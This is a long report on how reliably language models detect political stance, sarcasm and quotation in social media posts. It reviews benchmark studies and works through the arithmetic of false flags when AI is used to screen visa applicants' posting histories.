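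Stance is also harder to judge when the target is complicated. All five models tested by Li and colleagues did worse when the target was a whole claim than when it was a noun phrase. GPT-5.6's average F1 score was 0.71 for claims and 0.78 for noun phrases. "Hostility towards American culture" is a noun phrase, but deciding what counts as such hostility is closer to judging a claim.

Small changes to an instruction can matter as much as the choice of model. *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (Liu, 2026) tested 20 prompts with the same meaning, each asking models to sort questions by the type of answer needed, such as a number or a place. GPT-4o mini was right 80.8% of the time with the best wording and 54.6% with the worst. Llama 3.1 8B ranged from 75.6% to 39.2%. The task isn't political and both models are old, so the size of the effect may not carry over to stance. Taking a majority vote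 over ten wordings raised accuracy by about 9% and removed most of the variation. A seller who tries many wordings and reports only the best result can make a tool look far more accurate than it will be on new posts.

Screening also involves topics that are absent from a model's training data, such as last week's slogan or a newly founded protest group. None of the standard tests measures performance on such topics well. Li and colleagues call a target "unseen" if it is absent from the test's own training examples, but GPT-5.6's training data certainly included text about immigration and gun control. The three English collections are public and date from 2021 or earlier, so the models may even have been trained on the answers.

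Joseph and colleagues give an example of how quickly a clue to political stance can become outdated. Early in the pandemic, Senator Rick Scott of Florida posted in favour of masks, but within months he was expressing a mix of support and opposition. Sharing one of his posts could therefore mean different things in spring and autumn. A model whose training ended in between would have learned only the earlier meaning, and the benchmark scores do not measure how often that causes mistakes.

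### Would the same post get the same answer twice?

Models usually have a temperature setting that controls how much chance affects their choice of words. In *Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions* (2025), GPT-4 and GPT-4o labelled each text five times for distorted patterns of thinking. Agreement between runs, measured by a version of kappa for several judges, was 0.78 for GPT-4 at a temperature of 0.5 and 0.52 to 0.54 for GPT-4o at 0.7. Stance labels may vary less between runs, because favour and against are fewer and arguably less vague than the labels in that study. Liu set the temperature to zero, which removes most of the chance variation, and still found the large differences between wordings.

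Models also disagree with each other, mainly about posts that divide people. Nakamura and colleagues gave political texts to 13 models. Their figures imply that, on the tasks where human coders were more reliable, two models picked at random would differ on about 8% of the texts on which all three coders agreed and 27% of those on which the coders split. For most models, small changes to the prompt also altered more labels on the texts that split the coders.

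An agency could run several models and treat a post as unclear whenever they disagree. If it runs only one model once, whether an ambiguous post gets flagged will depend partly on the choice of model and the wording of the prompt. Agreement between models is weaker evidence that a reading is correct than it seems, though, because models trained on similar text can make the same mistake.

### The benchmark of politicians' posts

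*Whose Side Are You On?* (Osman, Kutlu and colleagues, November 2026) presents a benchmark of 4,600 posts by about 200 politicians from the ruling and opposition camps of 23 countries. It is meant to measure which politicians a language model's own responses favor. Each model answers five multiple-choice questions about a post, writes a reply to it, and writes a comment for sharing it as a quote post. A second model, Gemma-3-27B, then judges whether the reply and the comment support or oppose the post.

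Human annotators checked this judge on 35 cases. It was right about 31 of the direct replies (89%) and 28 of the quote replies (80%). With so few cases, the true accuracy could be quite different. A standard 95% confidence interval for a proportion, the Wilson interval, is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where p is the observed share, n is the number of cases and z is 1.96. For 31 out of 35 it runs from 74% to 95%, and for 28 out of 35 from 64% to 90%. The judge might therefore be wrong about one direct reply in twenty or one in four. The two intervals overlap so much that the check doesn't establish that quote replies are harder. To pin down an accuracy of 89% to within two points either way, Osman and colleagues would have needed nearly 1,000 cases.

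The judge's task was also easier than a screening tool's would be. It was given replies written by other models, which tend to be fluent and complete, along with the original post. Osman and colleagues had removed reposts and any post with a link or a mention of another account, since these often depend on outside context. The annotators could see the judge's label while deciding whether it was correct, which may have made them more lenient. A newer judge than Gemma-3-27B might well do better, but these figures don't measure how accurately AI reads travellers' posts.

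The benchmark is more informative about consistency. Gemma-3-12B gave the same answer to at least four of the five multiple-choice questions for 1,460 of 2,000 posts. Its direct reply and its quote comment both matched that answer for only 714 posts, or 36% of the 2,000. Much of the mismatch came from hedged replies, refusals and answers that missed the post's main point.

### Do a model's own politics affect its labels?

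Many models lean left when researchers ask for their opinions. *Large Means Left* (Exler, Schutera and colleagues, 2025) put the questions from a German voting-advice website to popular models and found that they sided with left-leaning parties, especially the larger models. Most of the models that Osman and colleagues tested favoured posts by Democrats over posts by Republicans. GPT-5.6 Luna consistently supported 42% and opposed 2% of the posts by Russian opposition politicians, compared with 4% and 17% of the posts by the ruling camp. Asking a model about its politics does not reliably reveal its leaning. In *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026), Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models placed themselves in the centre, but their answers to individual propositions put them on the libertarian left.

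A model with political opinions might still read posts correctly, just as a left-wing annotator can recognise a conservative post. One-sided errors on partisan subjects are more relevant evidence of misreading, and *Mitigating Biases of Large Language Models in Stance Detection* (2024) reports that they occur. Models showed relatively strong bias on abortion, feminism, Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton, and in most cases a larger bias went with a lower score. Political sympathy may not be the cause. If most of the text about Trump in a model's training data is critical, the model may learn to predict criticism, whatever opinions it gives about him.

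Human annotators have similar expectations. In *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?* (2026), human experts, GPT and Llama all rated news articles further left because of sentiment towards Democratic figures, and further right because of sentiment towards Republican figures. When annotators in the study by Joseph and colleagues contradicted Twitter users' own survey answers, they consistently erred in the liberal direction, for instance by reading Trump voters as anti-Trump. What people are willing to say on Twitter, where users lean left, may have misled them.

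If a model has the same political bias as the people who labeled the test posts, its score will not show that bias. A better test would use posts by people who have stated their views, change only the politicians' names in each sentence, and check whether the error rate changes.

### Are models now as good as people?

The best evidence for the models comes from Nakamura and colleagues, who found that most models matched their three coders, all PhD students. They also gave some of the texts to 165 crowd workers in the United States, who agreed with the coders clearly less. In *Beyond Polarization* (2026), four graduate students rated whether 40 statements supported or opposed a position. In 150 of 160 comparisons, the model came at least as close to the consensus of three students as the fourth student did. *Bridging Human and Model Perspectives* (2025) reports that Bojić and colleagues found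 GPT-4 labelled political stance more consistently than people did.

Careful human readers can still do better than models when the task is clear. *A Longitudinal, Multinational, and Multilingual Corpus of News Coverage* (2026) compared a model with two annotators on 150 sentences from reporting on the war in Ukraine. Agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.77 between the annotators, but only 0.62 and 0.58 between each of them and the model. The students in *Beyond Polarization*, by contrast, all agreed on only 15 of their 40 statements. Matching people who disagree that often is an easy standard to meet, and the 150 successful comparisons include ties.

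Many tasks in the comparison by Nakamura and colleagues involve identifying a text's topic, such as taxes or fiscal policy, rather than its author's stance. GPT-5.5 helped draft the coding instructions, which may have made them easier for models to follow, although the main findings also held for three studies with their original instructions. Half of the texts given to the crowd workers were those the models disagreed on most, so the workers would probably score higher on an ordinary sample.

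It is still fair to conclude that a good current model labels political text at least as well as a typical crowd worker. This makes the standard benchmarks harder to interpret, because crowd workers supplied the answer keys for SemEval-2016 and VAST. When two out of three workers misread a comment, a model loses a point for reading it correctly and gains one for repeating their mistake. GPT-5.6 may therefore read VAST's comments correctly more than 78.5% of the time, but nobody can tell how much more without better labels.

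None of these comparisons checks the labels against what the people who wrote the posts believe, which is what a visa officer wants to know. Lee and colleagues tested this with Debate.org users who had stated their party. From a single argument, often not about politics, GPT-4o guessed the party with an F1 score of 0.65, compared with 0.5 for random guessing. It did better when it could combine several texts by the same person.

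## Does reading a person's whole posting history help?

A longer posting history usually helps a model guess a person's political side. It is less reliable for working out what a particular post means, and every extra post gives a screening tool another chance to make a mistake.

### The forum study

Sucu and colleagues tested seven models on posts written in 2006 or earlier on politics.com, a US discussion forum. They kept the 257 members who had declared themselves on the left or the right. Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote a profile of each member from a random 70% of their posts. Each model then inferred whether the member was on the left or the right from 200 of the remaining posts, with and without the profile.

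| Model | Accuracy, post alone | Accuracy, post and profile |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-2 | 35.5% | 74.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 41.5% | 72.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 42.5% | 67.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 37.0% | 66.0% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 34.5% | 63.0% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 34.0% | 60.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 36.0% | 53.5% |

Tossing a coin for 200 posts would score 50%, plus or minus about 7 points. All seven models scored below that range on single posts, so the instructions are a more likely explanation than bad luck. Sucu and colleagues describe the task as a choice between left and right, but the prompt in their appendix allows a third answer, UNKNOWN. They had already removed every author without a declared side, so UNKNOWN could never be correct. A model that answered UNKNOWN for half the posts and was right about three-quarters of the others would score 37.5%, in the middle of the observed range.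 Sucu and colleagues don't report how often the models chose UNKNOWN.

Part of the gain from profiles may therefore come from models answering UNKNOWN less often. For a post like the one about tax cuts, which could be sarcastic or sincere, UNKNOWN is arguably the best answer, but this test counts it as a mistake.

A bigger problem is that the reference label is the author's declared affiliation. In every profile, the profile writer fills in a "political_leaning" field with left, right or unknown. A classifier could copy that field and be marked correct even if the post had nothing to do with politics. If a conservative argued for a liberal policy, a model that classified the post correctly could be marked wrong. Giving the models the profile without any post would have shown how much the post contributed, but Sucu and colleagues report no such test.

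The best score, 74%, is also uncertain. With 200 posts, its 95% interval runs from 68% to 80%, which includes the 68.5% that another method achieved in 2008 using records of which members quoted each other.

### Does the history help a model read the post?

*Contextualized Prompting For Stance Detection On Social Media* (Beck, Yazdani and colleagues, 2026) tested four mid-sized open models by giving them up to ten other tweets by the same author, chosen for their similarity to the tweet in question. Annotators had labelled each tweet by what they thought it said, so a model couldn't score well just by knowing the author's politics. With the extra tweets, average F1 rose by 4.5 points on tweets about US pandemic debates, didn't change on the SemEval tweets and fell by 3.2 points on tweets about company mergers. When the prompt also contained ten labelled examples, the changes were +0.8, −5.2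 and −6.5 points.

These averages don't show how many individual answers changed for better or worse. On 859 SemEval tweets, the extra posts corrected 136 of GPT-OSS-20B's answers and made 104 correct ones wrong. On the pandemic tweets, more than 90% of the newly wrong answers were "favour" or "against". Beck and colleagues conclude that a history can lead models to classify a neutral post as expressing an opinion.

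Soni, Kunjadiya and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing the Ecological Fallacy in Larger LMs with Human Context*, found a similar difference between judging people and judging posts. They trained simple classifiers on the output of Llama 3.1 8B. Adding the author's other texts raised the F1 score for guessing occupation from 47.5 to 53.6, but lowered the score for stance from 64.3 to 63.0. At least half of the authors in the stance data had only one tweet, so the test included little history. Further training the model on texts grouped by author raised its stance score with history to 67.1. Models can apparently learn to use a history, but an agency shouldn't assume that an off-the-shelf model already does.

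### Labelling people instead of posts

In *POLITISKY24*, Rostami, Rahimzadeh and colleagues (2025) labelled the stances towards Donald Trump and Kamala Harris of about 8,000 users of Bluesky, a social network similar to Twitter. They collected up to 1,000 recent posts and reposts per user. For each candidate, a search program picked the user's five posts that best matched support and the five that best matched opposition. A language model then labelled the user's stance from those posts without reading the whole history.

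Three experts labelled a sample of users. The best model tested, DeepSeek-Chat-v3, matched 81.2% of their labels. Its macro F1, an average that gives rare and common labels equal weight, was 66.2% for Trump and 72.6% for Harris.

| Stance | Users, according to the experts | Users, according to the model | Users on whom both agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| For Trump | 16 | 29 | 14 |
| Against Trump | 390 | 379 | 362 |
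| Neither, on Trump | 39 | 37 | 16 |
| For Harris | 219 | 199 | 164 |
| Against Harris | 50 | 69 | 40 |
| Neither, on Harris | 176 | 177 | 127 |

The model correctly identified 88.1% of users' stances on Trump. Because Bluesky's users lean left, always answering "against" would have been correct for 87.6%. On Harris, where opinions were more mixed, the model scored 74.4%, compared with 49.2% for always answering "for".

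The first row of the table is the most relevant to screening, which also looks for something rare. The model found 14 of the 16 Trump supporters but gave 15 other people the same label. Its false positive rate was only 3.5%, yet more than half of the people it labelled as supporters were not. The model's stated confidence probably wouldn't have revealed the problem, since it averaged 0.89 out of 1 for the 345 people labelled as Trump supporters in the full dataset.

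Rostami and colleagues also sorted the disagreements by cause. Faulty reasoning, particularly about sarcasm and irony, accounted for 32.9%. Another 24.6% involved posts open to more than one reading, such as one by a user who planned to vote for Harris but hated her. The model labeled this post support and the experts labeled it neither support nor opposition, and both answers are defensible. In 21.0% of cases, the search program had picked unhelpful posts. In most of the rest, the model overlooked a plain statement of support or failed to recognize a local symbol, such as a blue heart and a wave for the Democrats.

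### Newer tests of whole histories

Lee and colleagues measured how much GPT-4o gains from combining texts. On Reddit, they grouped up to 100 recent comments per user by forum and had the model guess the user's party from each group. For non-political forums, the F1 score rose from 0.61 for single texts to 0.80 when they took a majority vote among only the texts the model was most confident about. On Debate.org, the same method raised it from 0.62 to 0.69. The model did well on topics close to politics, such as religion, and worse on sports and fashion. It was also more confident about texts that mentioned Tesla or Taylor Swift.

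The Reddit users were easier to classify than most people would be, because Lee and colleagues chose them from two partisan forums where other members had approved of their comments. The model also could not label a user as neutral.

Knowing someone's general politics helps only a little in predicting their opinion on a specific issue. *Where Do Test-Time Scaling and Training Fall Short in Individual Stance Prediction?* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave models a Hacker News user's earlier comments and asked which of four to ten positions that user would take in a new discussion. The models could see the discussion but not the user's comment in it. Gemini 3.7 Flash was right 27.5% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 24.5%, compared with about 17% for random guessing. GPT-5.5 assigned the reference labels, so some of the apparent errors may be mistakes in the labels. An officer who uses an applicant's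 old posts to infer their opinion on something new is making the same kind of guess.

### How false flags add up

Many screening tools would judge each post separately and flag a person if any post looked bad. Let f be the false positive rate per post. The tool leaves one harmless post alone with probability 1 − f. If its errors are independent, it leaves all n posts alone with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. The chance that a harmless person gets at least one flag is therefore

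1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

| False positive rate per post | 100 posts | 1,000 posts | 5,000 posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1% | 10% | 39% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 63% | 99% |
| 1% | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

If one flagged post is enough to flag a person, a tool that is wrong about one harmless post in 1,000 would flag 63% of harmless people with 1,000 posts each. To flag only 1% of them, it could be wrong about no more than one post in 100,000. People who post more are also more likely to be falsely flagged. On the politics.com forum, 77 of the 408 members posted once and the most active member posted 6,885 times. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, each member who posted once would have a 0.1% chance of being falsely flagged, and the most active member would have a 99.9% chance.

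In practice, errors tend to cluster in the same people's posts. Suppose the tool wrongly flags 1% of the harmless posts by one person in ten, because of how that person writes, and never makes a mistake about anyone else. The average false positive rate is still 0.1%, but if everyone has 1,000 harmless posts, the affected tenth will average 10 false positives each while the rest have none.

| The tool flags a person after | Harmless people flagged, independent errors | Harmless people flagged, errors concentrated in one person in ten |
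|---|---|---|
| 1 post | 63% | 10% |
| 3 posts | 8% | 10% |
| 5 posts | 0.4% | 9.7% |

Requiring several flags protects well against scattered errors but hardly at all against a consistent misreading. In the case where errors are concentrated, each person affected gets about ten false flags, which an officer could easily mistake for a pattern of behaviour even though they may all come from the same misreading.

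Asking the model again may not reveal such a mistake either. Zhao and colleagues asked Gemini 3.7 Flash about each case four times. It gave only 1.29 different answers per case on average, and in about two-thirds of cases none of the four was right.

A higher threshold for the number of flagged posts misses people who post only one serious threat. It is also still more likely to wrongly flag people who post more, unless it rises with the number of posts. If errors are independent, a rule requiring three flagged posts would flag 88% of harmless people with 5,000 posts each.

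A single judgement of the whole history avoids this arithmetic, since the tool makes only one decision per person. Its error rate then has to be measured per person, as in PolitiSky24. But picking out the strongest posts first, as Rostami and colleagues did, brings back part of the problem, because the five most extreme posts out of 1,000 will usually look worse than the five most extreme out of 50.

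### Can a model read everything at once?

Many current models can accept thousands of short posts in one prompt, but they may not properly account for all of them. *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados, 2026) tested sixteen models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on easy tasks such as telling positive film reviews from negative ones. It used only items that every model had labelled correctly one at a time, then asked for totals over longer and longer lists. All the models got noticeably worse above 200 items. At 1,000 items none was right more than 40% of the time, and at 2,000 none reached 20%.

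An answer counted as right only if the total was exact, which is stricter than screening requires, since it would rarely matter whether a person had posted 60 or 61 complaints about a government. Omissions are more worrying. Chen and colleagues also tested models that had to list an answer for every item. In 171 of 4,620 runs, the models answered only the first part of the list, and in just 27 of those did they suggest splitting it into batches. The number of items mattered more than the length of the text. Adding enough irrelevant sentences to more than double the length made little difference.

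Combining the items seems to be harder than labelling them. *Oolong* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) gave four models the correct label for every item, and the models' scores rose by only 0.8 to 10.9 points. In *LongBench Pro* (2026), models averaged above 80 on finding information in long texts but 57.7 on combining what that information meant. The strongest models of late 2026 may handle longer lists. Until tests show that they do, it is safer to have the model label each post separately and count the labels with ordinary code, although the per-post errors then add up as described above.

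### Choosing the posts

An agency can save time by reading only a sample. Sucu and colleagues compared five ways of choosing the posts for a profile. Choosing posts by their political vocabulary gave 66.2% accuracy with 10 posts and 70.2% with 50. Choosing at random gave 63.3% with 10 posts and 70.6% with 20, but did worse with larger samples. Each figure comes from at most 250 test posts, so gaps of a few points may be due to chance. On this evidence, selecting political posts has no clear advantage over a moderate random sample.

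The word list is crude. It treats "wall" as a hot-button word, so a post about painting a garden wall would outrank one about voting. It also includes "maga" and "obamacare", which came into use after the forum posts were written. An agency with an outdated list would instead miss new slogans.

A repost may not express the user's own opinion. Reposts made up 30.5% of the 18.4 million posts that Rostami and colleagues collected, and the labelling method treated them like the user's own words. The model labelled 19.2% of "neither" cases as support, typically where someone had quoted a candidate or shared favourable news without comment. Rostami and colleagues don't give a separate error rate for reposts, so it isn't clear how many of these mistakes reposts caused.

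They also collected likes, but didn't use them to label anyone. According to Beck and colleagues, earlier work found that trained classifiers often did better with likes, reposts and follows than with text alone. A like can therefore be a useful statistical clue to someone's politics, but it is poor evidence that the person endorses every sentence in the post, since people also like posts because they are funny or written by a friend.

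### Old posts and changed minds

A person's older posts may express views they no longer hold. *Unifying the Extremes* (2025) tracked extremism scores over 24 months for Reddit users who joined a forum for "incels", a largely misogynistic subculture of men who describe themselves as involuntarily celibate. Their scores shifted, while those of general Reddit users showed no significant change. The scores also predicted, better than chance, who would join eight to ten months later. An average over two years would obscure such a shift, and could also hide a move away from extremism.

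The forum study doesn't establish how much old posts mislead a model, because its data was split at random and a profile may include posts written after the one being classified. Zhao and colleagues used only earlier comments. Their method was right 27.9% of the time with a user's most recent comments and 28.0% of the time with the comments most similar to the new discussion. An agency would therefore probably lose little accuracy by prioritizing recent posts, and would be less likely to judge people on views they no longer hold.

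Posting histories also have gaps. Beck and colleagues could no longer retrieve full information for about 80% of the tweets in three older English collections, because users had deleted them or made their accounts private, or Twitter had suspended the accounts. A screening tool can produce quite different results for two people who once wrote the same things if only one of them has deleted old posts.

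### Posts by the wrong person

All of this assumes that the account belongs to the applicant. If an agency's matching tool were wrong about one name in ten, like the model that Lermen and colleagues tested, even a perfect classifier would judge one matched applicant in ten on a stranger's opinions. Reading more of the stranger's posts wouldn't correct the mistake.

If an agency links an account to the wrong person, the classifier's results might not reveal the mistake. Zhao and colleagues had the small model Qwen3-8B read selected comments from a user's history, then replaced them with somebody else's. Accuracy fell only from 28.0% to 25.7%, a difference that could be chance. The method also used a second score based on the right person's history, so a complete mix-up might lower accuracy more. But when they swapped whole written profiles in a separate test, the F1 score again fell only slightly,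 from 20.7 to 19.2. Accuracy was already so low that it had little room to fall. Even so, an agency can't rely on strange results to expose a wrong match, and would need to confirm who owns an account before anyone reads the posts.

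## Can models recognise sarcasm, quotation and missing context?

A person who posts "Down with America" may mean it, mean the opposite, or be quoting someone else. Readers who can see the whole conversation can usually tell which, but a screening tool that receives only the post often can't. Tests show that models also make mistakes when the post itself makes the meaning clear.

### One slogan, four readings

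Consider four invented posts, with the United States as the target.

| Reading | The post | What it replies to | Author's stance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal | "Down with America" | A call to protest against US sanctions | Against |
| Sarcastic | "Down with America" | A friend's news that an American charity has paid for her operation | In favour |
| Quoted to condemn it | "A man on the tram shouted 'Down with America' at my brother-in-law from Ohio. I was ashamed." | Nothing | In favour or neither |
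| Quoted as news | "Protesters outside the embassy chanted 'Down with America' this morning." | Nothing | Neither |

The first two posts are identical, so a model given only their text will label both the same way and get at least one wrong. The missing information is in the post above. The two quotations contain everything a reader needs, so a model that labels either of them "against" has misread it.

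Sarcasm reverses the stance a post literally expresses, so a model that misses the joke about the charity records a grateful person as hostile. A model that takes "Great, another tax cut" at face value records a critic of the tax cut as a supporter.

Foreign journalists, whose accounts the State Department now reviews, quote slogans as part of their work and may post dozens a year without agreeing with any of them.

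### Intended and perceived sarcasm

Only the author knows for certain whether a post was sarcastic. Readers will miss some sarcasm and see some that the author never intended. Many tests record what readers perceived, even though an applicant's stance depends on what the applicant meant.

Zhang, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *SarcasmBench*, tested eleven language models on six collections. Four of them consist of tweets or similar short texts.

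| Test | Who supplied the labels | Share of sarcastic texts |
|---|---|---|
| Ghosh | Authors, by adding hashtags such as #sarcasm | 45% |
| SemEval-2018 Task 3 | Annotators, who checked tweets found through hashtags | 48% |
| Riloff | Annotators, who saw the tweets without their hashtags | 16% |
| iSarcasmEval (SemEval-2022 Task 6) | Authors, who labelled their own texts | 14% |

A hashtag also comes from the author, but only some authors add one, so sarcastic tweets without a hashtag can end up among the examples treated as sincere. Zhang and colleagues discarded 7,804 of Ghosh's 51,189 tweets, about 15%, as noise. Removing the hashtag before the test creates another problem, since some authors presumably added it because their words alone were unclear. iSarcasmEval avoids both problems and pairs each sarcastic text with a plain version that has the same meaning.

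GPT-4 Turbo, the strongest model in the comparison, scored an F1 of 0.765 on SemEval-2018 and 0.787 on a collection of comments from online debates. RoBERTa, a much smaller model trained on examples from each test, scored 0.720 and 0.699. But Zhang and colleagues report that the language models fell short on iSarcasmEval and Riloff.

The evidence doesn't establish that models can detect sarcasm that readers notice but not sarcasm that authors intend, because outside readers labelled the texts in Riloff too. Those two tests also contain far fewer sarcastic texts than the others. A trained classifier learns from its examples that sarcasm is rare, but a model given only instructions has no examples to learn this from.

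Showing the models a few labelled examples worked better than asking them to reason step by step. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people recognise sarcasm intuitively rather than through a chain of logic. Reasoning models have improved a great deal since 2024, so this finding may no longer hold.

Scores from 2022 are now mainly of historical interest. *IISERB Brains at SemEval 2022 Task 6* (2022) tested how well BERT, an older model, could classify the type of irony in tweets labelled by their own authors. BERT's F1 score was 0.23 for sarcasm and zero for both understatement and overstatement.

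A more recent test, *Sarc7* (2025), required models to sort sarcastic dialogue into seven types, such as deadpan, polite and self-deprecating. Gemini 2.5 did best, with a macro F1 score of 0.37. A model could fail this test and still detect sarcasm, since types such as "brooding" and "deadpan" are hard to tell apart. The survey *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (2025) concludes that larger models are not necessarily better at understanding sarcasm, particularly when it depends on culture or context.

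There seems to be no published score for a 2026 model on author-labelled sarcasm, and none for human readers on the same texts. Current models probably do better than GPT-4 Turbo, but it is not known how much better they do or how close they are to people.

There is even less evidence on political posts. The debate comments that Zhang and colleagues used are the closest match. Sucu and colleagues name sarcasm as a main difficulty in the political forum they studied but don't score it separately. In their Bluesky study, Rostami and colleagues identify sarcasm as a leading possible cause of errors about political stance, but they don't show what share of sarcastic posts the model misread.

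### Repeating words in order to reject them

Philosophers distinguish between using words and mentioning them. Someone who shouts "Down with America" at a rally uses the slogan, while someone who complains about hearing it on the tram mentions it. People engaged in counter-speech, which means arguing against hatred or false claims online, often have to mention what they oppose.

In *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) collected pairs of statements, one expressing hatred or misinformation and the other replying to it. They asked models whether each statement used the harmful language or only mentioned it. GPT-4 wrongly classified 20% of the replies to hatred and 23% of the replies to misinformation as using it.

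They then asked GPT-4 whether each text was itself hate speech or misinformation. It wrongly flagged 8.9% of the replies to hate speech, give or take five points, and 10.2% of the replies to misinformation. Across both topics, it wrongly flagged 15.8% of the texts in which it had failed to recognise a mention, compared with 4.5% of the others. It also wrongly flagged about 12% of the texts defending Jews, compared with 1% of those defending women.

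GPT-4 made more mistakes when a text contained quotation marks, even though these should make it easier to tell that the author is repeating someone else's words. Among replies to misinformation, it wrongly flagged 25% of those with quotation marks and 10% of those without. Gligorić and colleagues suggest that people quote word for word when the language is especially severe, so these texts contain more alarming words. The model did better when the author disagreed bluntly, with words such as "fake" or "lies".

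Better instructions removed most of the errors. Gligorić and colleagues explained the distinction to GPT-4, gave it examples and had it reason before deciding. False flags on answers to hatred fell from 8.9% to 1.6%, while the share of real hatred it caught fell only from 80% to 78%. If errors are independent, someone who posts 50 such answers still has a 54% chance of at least one false flag.

Other models did far worse on HateCheck, a test made up of short sentences written to probe particular weaknesses. Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher (2025), in *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions*, found that Llama-3-8B misclassified 93.75% of the sentences that quote hatred in order to denounce it. Such sentences are only a small part of the test, so the model's average F1 score on the whole test was still as high as 0.85, and an agency that looked only at that score would miss the problem.

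Melis and colleagues also tried adding an exception to the definition of hate speech, to make clear that offensive content isn't always hateful. Mistral-7B then wrongly flagged 23% of the misleading but harmless sentences, down from 35%. But it also missed 29% of the real hatred in disguised spelling, up from 21%.

The problem also affects other languages and larger models. *SEAHateCheck* (Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues, 2026) includes similar tests in Southeast Asian languages. A typical sentence, in translation, says that statements like "[group] are scum" are deeply hurtful. The table shows how often three commercial models correctly labelled such sentences "non-hateful".

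| Model | Tagalog | Thai | Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 14% | 32% | 15% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 19% | 17% | 11% |
| DeepSeek | 55% | 52% | 28% |

Most of these results are worse than a coin toss. Ng and colleagues kept a sentence only if three native speakers agreed on its label. This rule removed the hard cases, so it makes people look better than they would on ordinary posts, but it also means that the models failed on sentences that people found easy.

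o3-mini had the best overall score of the twelve models tested in all three languages. It also recognised 87% or more of the sentences that negate a hateful statement, so it could evidently handle "not" much better than quotation marks. DeepSeek's advantage on quotations comes at least partly from flagging less of everything. In Tagalog, it caught 71% of direct threats and 38% of implied insults, while o3-mini caught 97% and 88%.

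All these models date from early 2025 or before. Newer ones may have improved, but a related weakness has persisted. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026), published in November, tested four general-purpose language models and four moderation systems on slurs that the insulted group has reclaimed as a sign of pride. None reliably agreed with members of the communities concerned. Reclaimed slurs are harder than quotations because their meaning depends on who is speaking, which the text of the post may not reveal.

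Specialised moderation software may not solve these problems. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) describes earlier audits in which Perspective, Google's widely used toxicity detector, often classified legitimate counter-speech as hateful.

An agency also couldn't ignore everything inside quotation marks. As Gligorić and colleagues acknowledge, people can hide their own views behind a quotation, and someone may repost a slogan "for information" because they like it. People also find it hard to tell whether somebody is reporting a claim or making it. The tests described here use clear cases of condemnation, so they measure how often models wrongly flag critics but provide little evidence of how well models would catch a disguised supporter.

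### Comments about immigrants on TikTok

*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues, April 2026) studied comments on the TikTok accounts of six German parties. It counted a comment as anti-immigrant only if the comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy and portrayed immigrants negatively.

Crowd workers labelled 5,000 comments, 1,200 of them several times. An expert then relabelled 120 of those 1,200 without seeing the crowd's answers. The expert agreed with the crowd's majority on 88.3% of the 120 and with the model Qwen3.5 on 75.8%. The published counts imply the following split between the expert and the model.

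| | Expert: anti-immigrant | Expert: not anti-immigrant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5: anti-immigrant | 33 | 26 | 59 |
| Qwen3.5: not anti-immigrant | 3 | 58 | 61 |
| Total | 36 | 84 | 120 |

If the expert was right, the model caught 92% of the hostile comments but also flagged 31% of the 84 harmless ones, so only 56% of the comments it flagged were hostile. The crowd's majority wrongly flagged only 8 harmless comments, or about 10%. These percentages are rough because they rest on one expert's judgment of 120 comments. However, the gap between the crowd and the model is unlikely to be due to chance, because the expert judged both on the same comments.

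The expert's notes show two recurring mistakes. The model inferred references to immigrants that weren't there when comments were short or vague. It also treated support for restrictive immigration policy as hostility towards immigrants. One of the expert's notes reads "restrictive position, but no clear derogation". In visa screening, a model could similarly mistake criticism of American policy for hostility towards Americans.

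The expert check did not include GPT-5.2, the other model in the study, but the crowd's labels give some idea of its accuracy. Crowd workers confirmed 61% of the comments that GPT-5.2 had labelled anti-immigrant. When Hakimi and colleagues replaced the two questions with a single one, the figure was 49%, even though the single-question prompt included an instruction to treat ambiguous or sarcastic comments as harmless. With separate questions, the model flagged fewer comments merely because they combined a word about immigration with a negative tone. But on a small group of comments about border control, it still found hostility more often than the crowd did, by 49 percentage points.

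Hakimi and colleagues also used the labels to train small classifiers, which are cheaper to run on millions of posts. Classifiers trained on language models' labels were more confident in their errors than those trained on human labels. When trained on Qwen3.5's labels, they were more than 90% confident in 21% to 39% of their errors, depending on the classifier, compared with 2% to 14% when trained on human labels. An agency that asked people to check only the low-confidence flags would therefore miss many mistakes.

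### Images, emoji and replies

The people and models in the TikTok study all judged the comments without seeing the videos they responded to, because TikTok's research service does not supply the videos. The expert sometimes noted that it was impossible to tell whether a comment was related to immigrants without seeing the video. For example, "send them back" could refer to refugees or to faulty shoes.

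The best measurements of how much missing context reduces performance come from speech. *Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models on Spoken Sarcasm Detection* (2025) trained classifiers on the output of large models that had processed the words, sound and pictures of video clips. It used F1 scores to compare different combinations of these inputs.

| Information available | Chinese clips | English clips |
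|---|---|---|
| Words and pictures | 0.674 | 0.646 |
| Words and sound | 0.735 | 0.703 |
| Sound and pictures | 0.715 | 0.712 |
| All three | 0.747 | 0.733 |

Adding sound to words and pictures raised the score by seven to nine points, compared with only two or three for adding words to sound and pictures. Tone of voice therefore contributed more than the words did, and a tool that reads only a transcript of an applicant's videos would miss it.

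The meaning of a meme can also depend on its picture. The caption "Down with America" is probably sincere over a burning flag, but probably a joke over a photograph of cheese in a spray can. The 2025 survey of subjective language reports that systems combining several kinds of input consistently beat those using one kind on a benchmark of humour and sarcasm. This suggests that an agency should have a model examine the picture as well as the caption, but the benchmark result doesn't measure how many political memes a text-only tool would misread.

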